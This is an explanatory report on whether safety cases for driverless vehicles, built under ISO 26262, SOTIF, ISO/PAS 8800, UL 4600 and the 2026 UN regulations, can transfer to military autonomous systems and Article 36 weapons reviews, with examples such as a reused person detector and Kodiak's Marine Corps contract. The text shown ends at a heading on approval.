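# Can safety cases for self-driving vehicles carry over to military autonomous systems, and back?

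## Safety cases, weapons reviews and the same component in two worlds

Safety cases and weapons reviews are two procedures for deciding whether a machine may go into use. Makers of driverless vehicles write safety cases, and UN regulations on automated driving have been based on them since June 2026. States carry out weapons reviews because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Engineers do most of the work on safety cases, while military lawyers do most of it on weapons reviews, but the two groups increasingly assess the same technology. The software that lets a truck recognise a pedestrian can go into a military vehicle with little change, so a developer or ministry that has paid for one approval has good reason to ask how much of the work it can reuse.

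### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. It starts from a claim and states the context in which the claim should hold. The argument gives the reasons for believing the claim, and the evidence (test results, analyses, records from operation) supports the argument. Here is an invented example for a driverless truck, cut down to three lines:

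- Claim, with its context: on mapped Texas interstates, in daylight and dry weather, the truck will stop before it hits a person standing in its lane.
- Argument: the truck needs at most 160 metres to stop, and its person detector finds people at 200 metres or more.
- Evidence: braking tests with a full load, and detection trials with dummies and volunteers in the same light and weather.

These lines can fail separately. A heavier trailer increases the stopping distance, so the argument may fail even though every detection trial remains valid. At night, the braking tests still support the claim, but the detection trials are no longer relevant to it. A safety case used outside its original context may be only partly sound, and someone has to review it to find out which parts still hold.

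The driverless-truck developer Kodiak AI (2026) defines its own safety case in much the same terms and ties it to a defined operating environment. Kodiak uses one AI architecture everywhere but writes a distinct safety case for each environment. It completed one for industrial hauling in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico, where 35 trucks were running with nobody in the cab by mid-2026. A second, for long-haul highway freight, builds on the first. Kodiak reported that 84% of the claims and evidence in this second case were materially complete in February, and 93% at the end of August. The figure had reached 99% by the end of October, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). It measures how much of the work is finished, not the probability of safe driving. It is more telling that Kodiak had to build a new argument at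 all when its trucks moved from the oilfields to the interstate, even though the company and the AI architecture stayed the same and both uses were civilian.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. The truck's person detector is a learned component, usually a neural network. Engineers choose the network's structure and give it many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of internal numbers, until its output matches the marks. The trained network takes in a new camera frame and outputs boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a score for how strong the match is.

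Traditional software assurance relies heavily on engineers reading the code. If one engineer has written a rule that the truck brakes for any object closer than 50 metres, another can find the line, compare it with the requirement and spot a mistake. An engineer can learn very little from the code of a neural network that detects people, because the code only describes multiplications and additions. Retraining the network to find horses would change its behaviour but leave the code the same. Its ability to detect people depends on its weights, and no reader can point to the weight that handles a person in a wheelchair or a child half hidden behind a parked car.

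So engineers have to rely mostly on testing, which is also incomplete. In *Automotive and defence can learn from each other*, the safety engineer Monkhouse contrasts automated driving with crash tests. Real collisions rarely happen at the exact speed and angle used in the laboratory, but the tests are representative enough for manufacturers to extrapolate from them. Automated driving involves an almost infinite range of road layouts, weather and traffic behaviour, so a vehicle is far more likely to meet a situation nobody has validated. Engineers end up releasing something that "can never be fully analysed or fully tested". Self-learning algorithms and fleet-wide updates also mean a vehicle might handle the same scene differently from one week to the next.

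Lawyers have noticed the same opacity. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls many AI-enabled weapons black boxes and connects this with the ability of machine learning systems to adapt in real time. The connection is loose, because a network whose weights are frozen before it is fielded is just as hard to interpret as one that keeps adapting.

### What the law asks of a weapon

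International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules matter most for a machine that recognises people. Distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require planners and commanders to take practical steps to protect civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing means that keep civilian harm low, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

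A weapons review under Article 36 examines whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asks reviewers to consider a weapon's design together with how forces will use it, since a weapon may pass in one role and fail in another. Reviewers must consider normal or expected use but do not have to foresee every misuse. States must also review weapons they buy off the shelf, and must review a weapon again if it is modified after passing.

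Reviewers cannot determine in advance whether civilian harm would be excessive, because that depends on the facts of the particular attack. The ICRC accepts that commanders in the field will usually make that judgement. A reviewer can establish beforehand whether the weapon is capable of lawful use in foreseeable situations, and the approval can carry conditions to be written into the rules of engagement.

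A weapons review resembles a safety case in that its verdict holds only for a stated use. But a safety engineer asks how often a self-driving truck will hurt somebody by accident, whereas a weapons reviewer asks whether the users of a device meant to do harm can direct and limit that harm as the law requires.

### Dual use in practice

A technology is dual-use when it has both civilian and military applications, as Kodiak's driving system does. In December 2023 Kodiak launched a military prototype, a Ford pickup with the same software as its long-haul trucks but tougher sensor housings, according to the engineering society SAE's *Q&A* (2024). In February 2026 the US Marine Corps gave Kodiak a contract to put its driving system on a vehicle called ROGUE-Fires. Kodiak calls the system dual-use and says it will draw on its "existing software stack and hardware interfaces". The vehicle is a light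 tactical truck that carries a launcher with two anti-ship missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Kodiak AI lands Marine Corps deal to add driverless tech* (2026). Forterra, another driverless-technology company, won a contract for the same platform in January 2025, and Congress has since provided $59 million for the programme's autonomy kits for fiscal 2026. Both contracts are for driving the vehicle, and neither company's announcement describes its software as choosing the missiles' targets.

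The US Army is looking at a more domestic use, the Defense Department's non-tactical fleet of more than 150,000 sedans, vans and trucks, which move people and supplies around its bases. Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, reports that five commercial teams have reached the testing stage of a competition with up to $30 million in prizes. At Fort Benning in Georgia, people will first drive the vehicles by hand to map the roads. Development and safety tests will follow, with a safety driver on board before any driverless running. The routes leave out the airfield, the ammunition supply points and the tactical compounds, so the surroundings are not very different from those in a civilian town. Forterra is also among the five teams, in partnership with the robotaxi company May Mobility, and says it has also helped with dozens of casualty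 evacuations in Ukraine.

Civilian technology can also reach a weapon without its maker's cooperation. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the fatal drone chose its final target by itself. It flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside them, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell the modules in Russia, but resale markets supply them (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The experts think an operator set a course for the petrol station and the software then picked out something it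 had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank.

This account comes from one side in a war, and the newspaper's photographs show modules from two other drones, not the wreckage from the fatal attack. Still, the evidence goes beyond missing antennas, which would be equally consistent with a drone on a fixed course. The module in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, and the experts say its code revealed which kinds of target the software had been trained to attack. But reading the code does not answer questions about performance, such as how often the software would mistake something else for a propane tank, or whether it would respond at all to people sheltering nearby.

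The civilian part in Zaporizhzhia was a circuit board. Kodiak's contract with the Marines involves something much closer to a finished product, a driving system whose learned components are already trained. Any assurance work on the board would concern things like heat and computing faults. The driving system also comes with claims about how it behaves around people, and difficulties arise when those claims are reused.

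### One detector, three uses

Suppose an army buys the person detector from the driverless truck and installs it, with its weights unchanged, in three places.

| Use | Where the detector goes | What follows when it reports a person | Nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An unarmed military supply truck | The truck brakes or steers away | The US Army's trials on its bases |
| B | An armed vehicle, to avoid hitting people | The vehicle brakes or steers away | The Marine Corps missile carrier |
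| C | A weapon system, to nominate people as targets | The person becomes a candidate for attack | The drone swarm reported near Bakhmut |

Use A resembles the civilian job, and on a quiet base the two may be nearly the same. On a supply route near a front line, the light, the roads and people's clothing could all be outside the conditions of the original trials. In use B the detector does the same work as in A, but the vehicle around it is a weapon system, so both engineers and weapons reviewers have an interest in it. Use C keeps the network but reverses its purpose, and the label "person" becomes too coarse. A truck should avoid everybody, so its detector never had to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering.

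Use C has already occurred, though the evidence for its best-known instance is thinner than the evidence for the Marine Corps contract. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years ago. The statement that AI identified the targets comes from the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Such attacks remain exceptional. Meduza reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator has already chosen. But Monkhouse, who compares civil and military vehicles at some length, leaves out lethal force because humans will continue to oversee it for the foreseeable future, which is no longer a safe assumption after Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia.

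Whether the truck's safety case still counts for each use may depend on the part in question: the methods its engineers followed, the arguments they made, the evidence they gathered or any approval they won.

The same question arises when a developer with military experience wants to put a vehicle on public roads. Kodiak AI says that driving off-road for military customers, in vibration, dust and poor visibility, better prepares its system for the highway. Monkhouse expects military vehicles to navigate a simpler environment, hostile action aside, than a city full of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Both can be right, because rough ground strains a vehicle's sensors without testing how well it detects people on a crowded street. A civilian regulator would want to know how many people the system had encountered, since there would be few in a long drive across empty desert.

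## How ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800 treat learned components

Engineers who write safety cases for road vehicles draw on three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), adds harm caused by systems that are working exactly as designed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds AI. All three apply to functions and components, such as automatic braking or a camera's software, whereas UL 4600 and the new UN regulations apply to a driverless vehicle as a whole.

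### Faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that malfunctioning electronics cause. The work starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list the ways the whole vehicle could misbehave, such as braking for no reason or failing to brake, and place each one in a driving situation. They then rate it on three scales:

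- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and reflects how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the failure matters.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that the people involved could hardly prevent the harm.

A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Below A is QM, for "quality management", which means the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) includes the whole table. If no rating is zero, the sum of the three digits determines the result: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

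If a fault in the driverless truck stops a braking command from reaching the brakes on a busy interstate, people could die (S3). The truck spends most of its operating time in such traffic (E4), and nobody is in the cab to step in (C3), so the hazard rates ASIL D. With an alert driver who could easily brake manually (C1), the same fault would rate only ASIL B. Automation therefore tends to raise ratings even when the hardware stays the same.

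A safety goal inherits its level from the hazard, and the hardware and software requirements that serve the goal inherit the same level. For software, a higher level calls for more rigorous development. The standard does not require engineers to measure how often the software fails and compare the result with a limit. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counted 83 software methods in the standard, including coding guidelines, design reviews and several kinds of test, with stronger recommendations at higher levels. This approach rests on the assumption that careful work leaves few enough bugs.

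Nearly all of this work involves comparing the software with a specification, and a learned component doesn't have a complete one. Nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so engineers train a network on examples instead. The training set can't serve as the specification, because it covers only the images somebody collected rather than every possible input, and dangerous situations are often rare in it. Engineers also can't check the network by reading its weights.

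Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard each obstacle makes unusable, weighting the methods by how strongly ISO recommends them. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods cannot be used, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, three quarters of the verification methods cannot be used, though testing is almost unaffected. A pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most a quarter of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods can still be used.

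These figures come from two researchers' reading of a list, so they measure how well the standard fits machine learning, not how dangerous any network is. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had earlier reached a similar conclusion, finding that about 40% of the techniques for individual software units did not apply to machine learning at all. Some of these, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes, make sense only for code. Other techniques carry over well, such as fault injection, which engineers can do by breaking a network's connections or changing its weights at random.

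Salay and colleagues also note that training can produce quite different weights even when the data stay the same. A retrained network may therefore behave much like the old one but have a very different internal structure, and any part of the earlier assessment that relied on that structure has to be redone.

One way to keep ISO 26262 useful is to surround the network with a simple monitor that engineers can specify and inspect. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes such a "safety cage" for a network that estimates how much charge is left in a car battery. A bad estimate could lead to overcharging and, at worst, a runaway rise in temperature. The monitor reads voltage and temperature and blocks any estimate that could lead to that outcome. If the monitor can catch every way the network might fail, the strictest requirements apply to the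 monitor instead of the network. Otherwise, some of them still apply to the network.

That condition is much harder to meet for a person detector. A simple program can check a battery's temperature, but a program that checks camera images for pedestrians the detector missed would itself have to recognise pedestrians. Radar and lidar can independently check whether something is in the road. Salay and colleagues also suggest rejecting any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, which removes some false alarms but doesn't help find people the detector missed.

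### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 assumes that a function is safe as long as it works as intended. That is reasonable for a brake circuit, but usually in doubt for a learned component. Even if the truck's camera is clean, its processor makes no errors and its network's weights are intact, the network could miss a man in a dark coat at dusk because the training images contained few people like him. Fault analysis would not find this problem, because nothing has broken.

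SOTIF covers such cases. ISO (2022) defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, and singles out machine learning as an area where the causes it lists are especially relevant. A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in what the system can do as designed. It can lie in the specification, as when nobody thought to require the truck to react to a person lying on the road, or in the performance, as when the requirement exists but the detector's range shrinks at dusk. The dusk and the dark coat are triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

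Several weaknesses may have to coincide before anyone gets hurt. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that steers the car while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For an accident to happen, something in the scene must cause a wrong steering path, the driver must be inattentive, and something else must prevent the camera from detecting the inattention. An engineer who tests the steering and the camera separately could miss the combination.

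SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The detector misses people in dark clothes at dusk, and the engineers have seen it happen | The detector finds people in daylight, and tests confirm it |
| Unknown | The detector misses people carrying large sheets of glass, and nobody has tried it | The detector copes with people in fancy dress, and nobody has tried that either |

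Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios and then improve the system, restrict its use or hand control to a person. For the truck, they might add an infrared camera or forbid driving after sunset. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with long test drives and simulations, and any they find move to the top row of the table. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios, because passing tests of the known ones reveals little about the unknown ones. Learned components make the search harder, since they can fail on images that no human would consider difficult.

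Engineers cannot find every unknown hazardous scenario, so they need a rule for when to stop looking. This rule, the acceptance criterion in SOTIF, can be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. It can also be a general principle, such as that the system must be at least as safe as whatever it replaces, or that its benefits must outweigh any new risks. Companies then turn the criterion into validation targets, which are measurable results to achieve for particular kinds of scenario in simulation, on test tracks or on the road.

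Abbaspour and colleagues use an illustrative limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. A company relying on driving alone would need about 3 million kilometres without an event (the natural logarithm of 20, times a million) to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets this limit. If one event occurred, it would need about 4.7 million in total. The calculation assumes that events occur independently at a constant rate, that the test roads resemble those where the vehicle will be used, and that the software doesn't change during testing. Retraining the detector after 2 million kilometres would, strictly speaking, restart the count. Companies therefore combine road driving with simulation and targeted tests, and have to argue that the simulation is realistic enough.

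SOTIF doesn't cover everything that ISO 26262 leaves out. It excludes cyberattacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use.

### Perception in parts rated QM

A QM rating under ISO 26262 can lead a company to leave a component out of its safety analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argue that this is a mistake for AI-based perception. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they keep watching the road. A perception module checks that the car is within the feature's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions it is designed for. In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the module places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car computes a bad path and leaves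 its lane.

In their fault analysis, the Qualcomm engineers rated the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2. The digits add up to six, so the result is QM and the hazard needs no integrity level. They added that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. They gave the hazard the same severity and controllability in their SOTIF analysis, but SOTIF requires the team to assess the residual risk whenever both are above zero, even if exposure is low.

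In this worked example, the Qualcomm team assumed that the residual risk was too high and did not measure it, so the example can't be used to estimate how often such modules cause accidents. It still shows that a QM label is a poor reason to skip the SOTIF analysis.

The requirements also show how much a perception module relies on the rest of the vehicle. One allows the module a single false classification in ten hours of driving, which at 100 km/h is one per 1,000 kilometres. The limit for undesired events is one per million kilometres, so no more than one false classification in a thousand may cause such an event. Other sensors, the driver and a confidence check have to prevent the rest from causing one. The confidence check alerts the driver and slows the car if the module's score for being inside the ODD drops below 0.80.

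### A lifecycle for AI

SOTIF identifies the right problem but gives less guidance on building the component. When it was still a draft, Salay and Czarnecki remarked that it had no detailed software development requirements like those in ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 fills some of that gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is more provisional than a full international standard.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), accepts that AI has too many applications and is changing too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee low risk. It concentrates on helping each project build its own assurance argument, the safety-case argument for the AI. Hazard analysis remains under ISO 26262 and SOTIF. Skoglund and colleagues explain that, within a single camera system, the trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while a conventional program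 that resizes the images beforehand remains under ISO 26262.

The lifecycle begins with the input space, meaning everything the AI system should be able to handle. This includes the roads and weather in the ODD and technical properties of the data, such as image resolution. Engineers translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the AI, and these into requirements for the data. They train the model, verify it against its requirements and validate it inside the larger system. If it falls short, they can change the data, the model or the AI system's task, for instance by narrowing the ODD or adding a second sensor.

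After release, the company collects data from the field, checks whether its assumptions still hold and periodically re-evaluates the assurance argument. If it retrains the model, it must validate and approve the new version before putting it into vehicles. These steps are the main defence against distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and those of use. Such a shift can develop gradually even if the system was sound at release.

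ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general and does not go into the details of particular techniques such as deep neural networks. The gap is wider for the large language models that some carmakers want to use. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines such models in vehicles, including the hazard that a slow model sends a steering command too late. It concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and SOTIF are "currently incomplete" for these models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour agrees with human values.

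### A stop-sign detector, step by step

In January 2025, the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 by Richard Hawkins of the University of York. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a traffic sign detector from the vehicle's safety needs to tests of the finished model. The example illustrates the method and does not certify a product, but it is detailed enough to show where a safety argument of this kind is strong and where it needs more support.

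| Level | What Hawkins requires |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | No more than a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles |
| Learned component | Detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres; avoid false detections with a probability above 99% per frame; locate signs to within 1.2 metres |
| Trained model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across stated ranges of weather, light, obscuration and damage |
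| Data | Images like those from the vehicle's camera; UK signs only; accurate boxes; equal numbers of each sign; every viable combination of conditions |

The permitted number of misses comes from a safety analysis under ISO 26262. Engineers combine this number with the number of stop signs a vehicle is likely to encounter to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The 80-metre distance is based on the car's top speed and worst braking performance, because the car has to stop without braking violently.

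The 95% figure supports the limit per 1,000 miles only if engineers also know how missed frames cluster. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 80 metres in about six seconds, so a camera taking ten pictures a second gives it about 60 chances to detect a stop sign. If the detector misses 5% of frames at random, the chance of missing ten in a row is about one in 10 trillion, and the car will practically always stop. But a detector could also score 95% by finding 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and missing the twentieth in every frame, perhaps because a branch hides part of it. If the car met 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it would then drive past five of them without stopping. Hawkins allows for clustered misses by having the system architect specify how many detections the vehicle needs for each sign.

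False detections matter too, because a car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind. This requirement is worded a little ambiguously, but it most sensibly means that the detector should report no sign in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign. At ten frames a second, that allows up to six false detections a minute, so the decision software must wait for several detections before braking, which uses up some of the 80 metres.

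Hawkins then combines the three requirements in one score, the mean average precision. It reflects how many of the real signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well its boxes match the correct ones. The match is the area a detected box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. A single score makes models easier to compare, but Hawkins warns that engineers have to justify the threshold of 0.90 by showing that meeting it satisfies all three original requirements.

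The location requirement shows why that warning is necessary. If the model puts a sign 75 centimetres wide 1.2 metres too far to the left, its box doesn't touch the correct one, and the match is zero. If it puts the sign 1.2 metres too far away, at 81.2 metres instead of 80, the box is only about 1.5% too narrow and too short, and the match is still about 97%. Because the score barely changes with errors in distance, engineers would have to check distance separately.

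The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 classes of traffic sign, for a vehicle that will drive in the UK. The developers argue that their own camera has the same resolution and performs comparably, and they remove signs that British roads don't use. This is convincing for stop signs, because both countries use the same red octagon, but the full set of signs would still lack the British ones that Germany doesn't use.

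The requirement to cover every viable combination of conditions is also demanding. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, or more than 74,000 across the 43 classes of sign. One image of each would exceed the whole dataset. The word "viable" lets the developers drop the many combinations that are impossible or irrelevant, but someone has to decide which those are. The developers in the example found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. They used simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and checked random samples of the generated images.

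The developers took a network from an autonomous truck and trained it further, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar enough scenes. The old weights were only a starting point, and the new model still had to meet all of its own requirements, so this example does not settle the broader question of whether a part assessed for one vehicle is fit for another. They trained many candidates, chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms, and recorded their reasons in a log.

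People who had not worked on development assembled the verification data. They added extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Fog was a particular concern with this camera, and the aim was to show that the model would spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, which is a setting for the artificial haze in the images. Engineers would still have to relate that setting to visibility in metres and test human drivers under the same conditions before they could claim that the model matches a human.

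Even so, Hawkins's chain of requirements lets an assessor see which assumption connects fog in a test image to a car that fails to stop, whereas a score of 0.90 alone would give the assessor nothing to question. The method also lets developers report known weaknesses to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can then compensate for them, for example by giving the car a map of stop signs or preventing it from driving in thick fog.

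### New editions and the limits of scope

ISO is revising all three documents but has not finished any of the new editions. Comments on a working draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, the vocabulary for ISO 26262, closed on 3 March 2026, and the 2018 edition is still the published one. ISO began work on a draft of the second edition of SOTIF, which will replace the 2022 edition, on 3 July 2026, according to its project page for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

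ISO/PAS 8800 will change most. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts may add detail for particular methods such as machine learning. A technical report with more worked cases is also under way. The German standards body DIN lists it as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, with a start date of 2 June 2026. For now, ISO's road-vehicle standards have no detailed rules for neural networks, so companies have to defend their own choices.

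Both the current documents and the drafts are limited to electronics in "series production road vehicles, excluding mopeds", in ISO's wording for ISO/PAS 8800. The scope statements mention neither military vehicles nor weapons. An ordinary production pickup that an army drives around a base plausibly falls within scope. The Marine Corps missile carrier would be much harder to include, and a detector that nominates people as targets is not doing a road vehicle's job. Military engineers can borrow the methods for any of these, but outside the stated scope they would have to justify for themselves why each method still fits.

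## How UL 4600 and the 2026 UN regulations judge a whole driverless vehicle

A detector can meet every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 and still be installed in a truck that follows other traffic too closely or stops in a dangerous place, so somebody has to assess the whole vehicle. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to cover. In June 2026 the UN forum where governments negotiate common vehicle rules adopted two legal texts that require manufacturers to produce a safety case. None of these documents contains a driving test that every vehicle must pass, so much depends on who examines the safety case and what the company measures after launch.

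### A standard for the argument

UL 4600 covers machines that move without human supervision. Besides self-driving cars, UL mentions mining and farm vehicles and light drones, a much wider range than the production road vehicles ISO covers. The standard lists the topics a safety case must address but has no pass/fail criteria for safety and lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable.

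Suppose one truck company accepts as many deaths per mile from its trucks as human drivers cause, while another accepts a tenth as many. Both could conform to UL 4600 if they argued their safety cases properly. Conformity is a sign that the safety case is complete, but a buyer would still have to look up how much risk the company had accepted.

Most of the standard consists of prompt elements, items for the safety case to address. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, compare them to the question "Have you considered this?" Some prompts are mandatory, and others range from required to recommended. If a required prompt doesn't apply, the company has to record why. For instance, a prompt about vulnerable road users might lead the truck's engineers to think about a driver lying under a broken-down car, a case their trials with standing dummies did not cover.

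The prompts also cover machine learning, from the quality of the training data to how a network handles unfamiliar scenes. Much of this overlaps with ISO/PAS 8800, and a company can reuse work done under that standard as evidence. UL also accepts work done under MIL-STD-882, the US military's system-safety standard. A developer could use the same hazard analysis for military and civilian customers, though an assessor might still find it inadequate for public roads.

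UL 4600 requires an independent assessor to check the safety case against the standard's prompts and look for gaps in the argument or the evidence. The assessor may work for the developer if he or she is independent enough of the people who built the vehicle. The assessor leaves it to the company, or a regulator if there is one, to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for public roads.

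### Measurements that can refute a claim

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement, attached to a claim in the safety case, that can show the claim to be false. Wagner and Carlan of Edge Case Research, which helped UL develop the standard, distinguish lagging indicators from leading ones. Lagging indicators count harm and near misses, such as deaths, other crashes and traffic violations. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, can reveal a problem before anybody gets hurt.

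Suppose the driverless truck needs 160 metres to stop, and the company claims in its safety case that the detector first detects no more than one person in 1,000 at a shorter distance. Over a summer, the fleet encounters 5,000 people and detects 12 of them late. If the claim were true, the company would expect at most five late detections, and 12 or more would occur by chance only about once in 180 summers. The claim is therefore probably false, even though there has been no accident, and any argument that depends on it is probably unsound.

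For this indicator, the truck can log a person it detected late but not one it never detected. To count the people it missed, the company needs another sensor or staff who review recordings.

Wagner and Carlan recommend linking each claim to live data, so that engineers quickly learn which parts of the argument a new measurement or software change has undermined. If an indicator goes outside its limit, the company may have to ground the fleet while engineers find the cause. At launch, every indicator should be within its limit, but there won't be enough driving data for much confidence in that result. Wagner and Carlan would still let a company launch on the strength of its testing, engineering discipline, safety culture and monitoring plans, without conclusive proof that it has met its risk target. They also warn companies against setting low standards at launch in the expectation that later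 updates will fix the bugs. Other road users bear the remaining uncertainty in the meantime, and UL 4600 sets no limit on it.

### The UN's two texts

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) and a UN Regulation on automated driving systems. The two have largely the same technical content but belong to different treaties. As Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, the GTR is a non-binding template under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement and binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Those countries recognise each other's approvals.

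The GTR is now GTR No. 26. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the "approval of motor vehicles with regard to their Automated Driving Systems" and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, a much longer wait than the "roughly one month" that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June.

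Both texts apply to systems that can do all the driving within their ODD, including those that hand control back to a person at its edge. Such a system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and be free from unreasonable risk. Neither requirement has a numerical threshold. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry in a database of UN vehicle papers, summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the human comparison, with no single approach presumed better. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the US, objects that nobody can yet measure the comparison. It makes the same objection to the rule that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because some collisions are unavoidable even when the system works properly.

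The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which sets out the processes and responsibilities for finding hazards and controlling changes over the vehicle's life. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. These audits examine the company more than the vehicle. For example, they can establish that somebody is responsible for investigating late detections, but not that the detector works well.

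Evidence about the vehicle comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation allows millions of repetitions, but a simulated truck that stops in 150 metres when the real one needs 160 will pass tests that the real one would fail. Manufacturers therefore have to show that their simulation tools are credible and state the tools' limits. The Alliance considers these rules far too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, but it also complains that they don't define how much validation is enough.

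The safety case brings this evidence together, and the authority can run its own tests. Draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would let assessors choose scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. If the vehicle has a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show that it has dealt with the problem before approval.

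Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles after launch, notify authorities promptly of critical events, and report periodically on wider trends. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, wants reports to include the miles driven, because a crash count means little without them. The Alliance worries that a threshold of "medical attention" would lead to trivial reports, since it could include someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage.

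Some of these reports may eventually use safety performance indicators. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented tests of several candidates in October 2026, using recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But the recordings come from a study of human drivers, and a driverless car could keep a safe distance from the car in front while failing to notice a cyclist.

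### Approval, and who gives it

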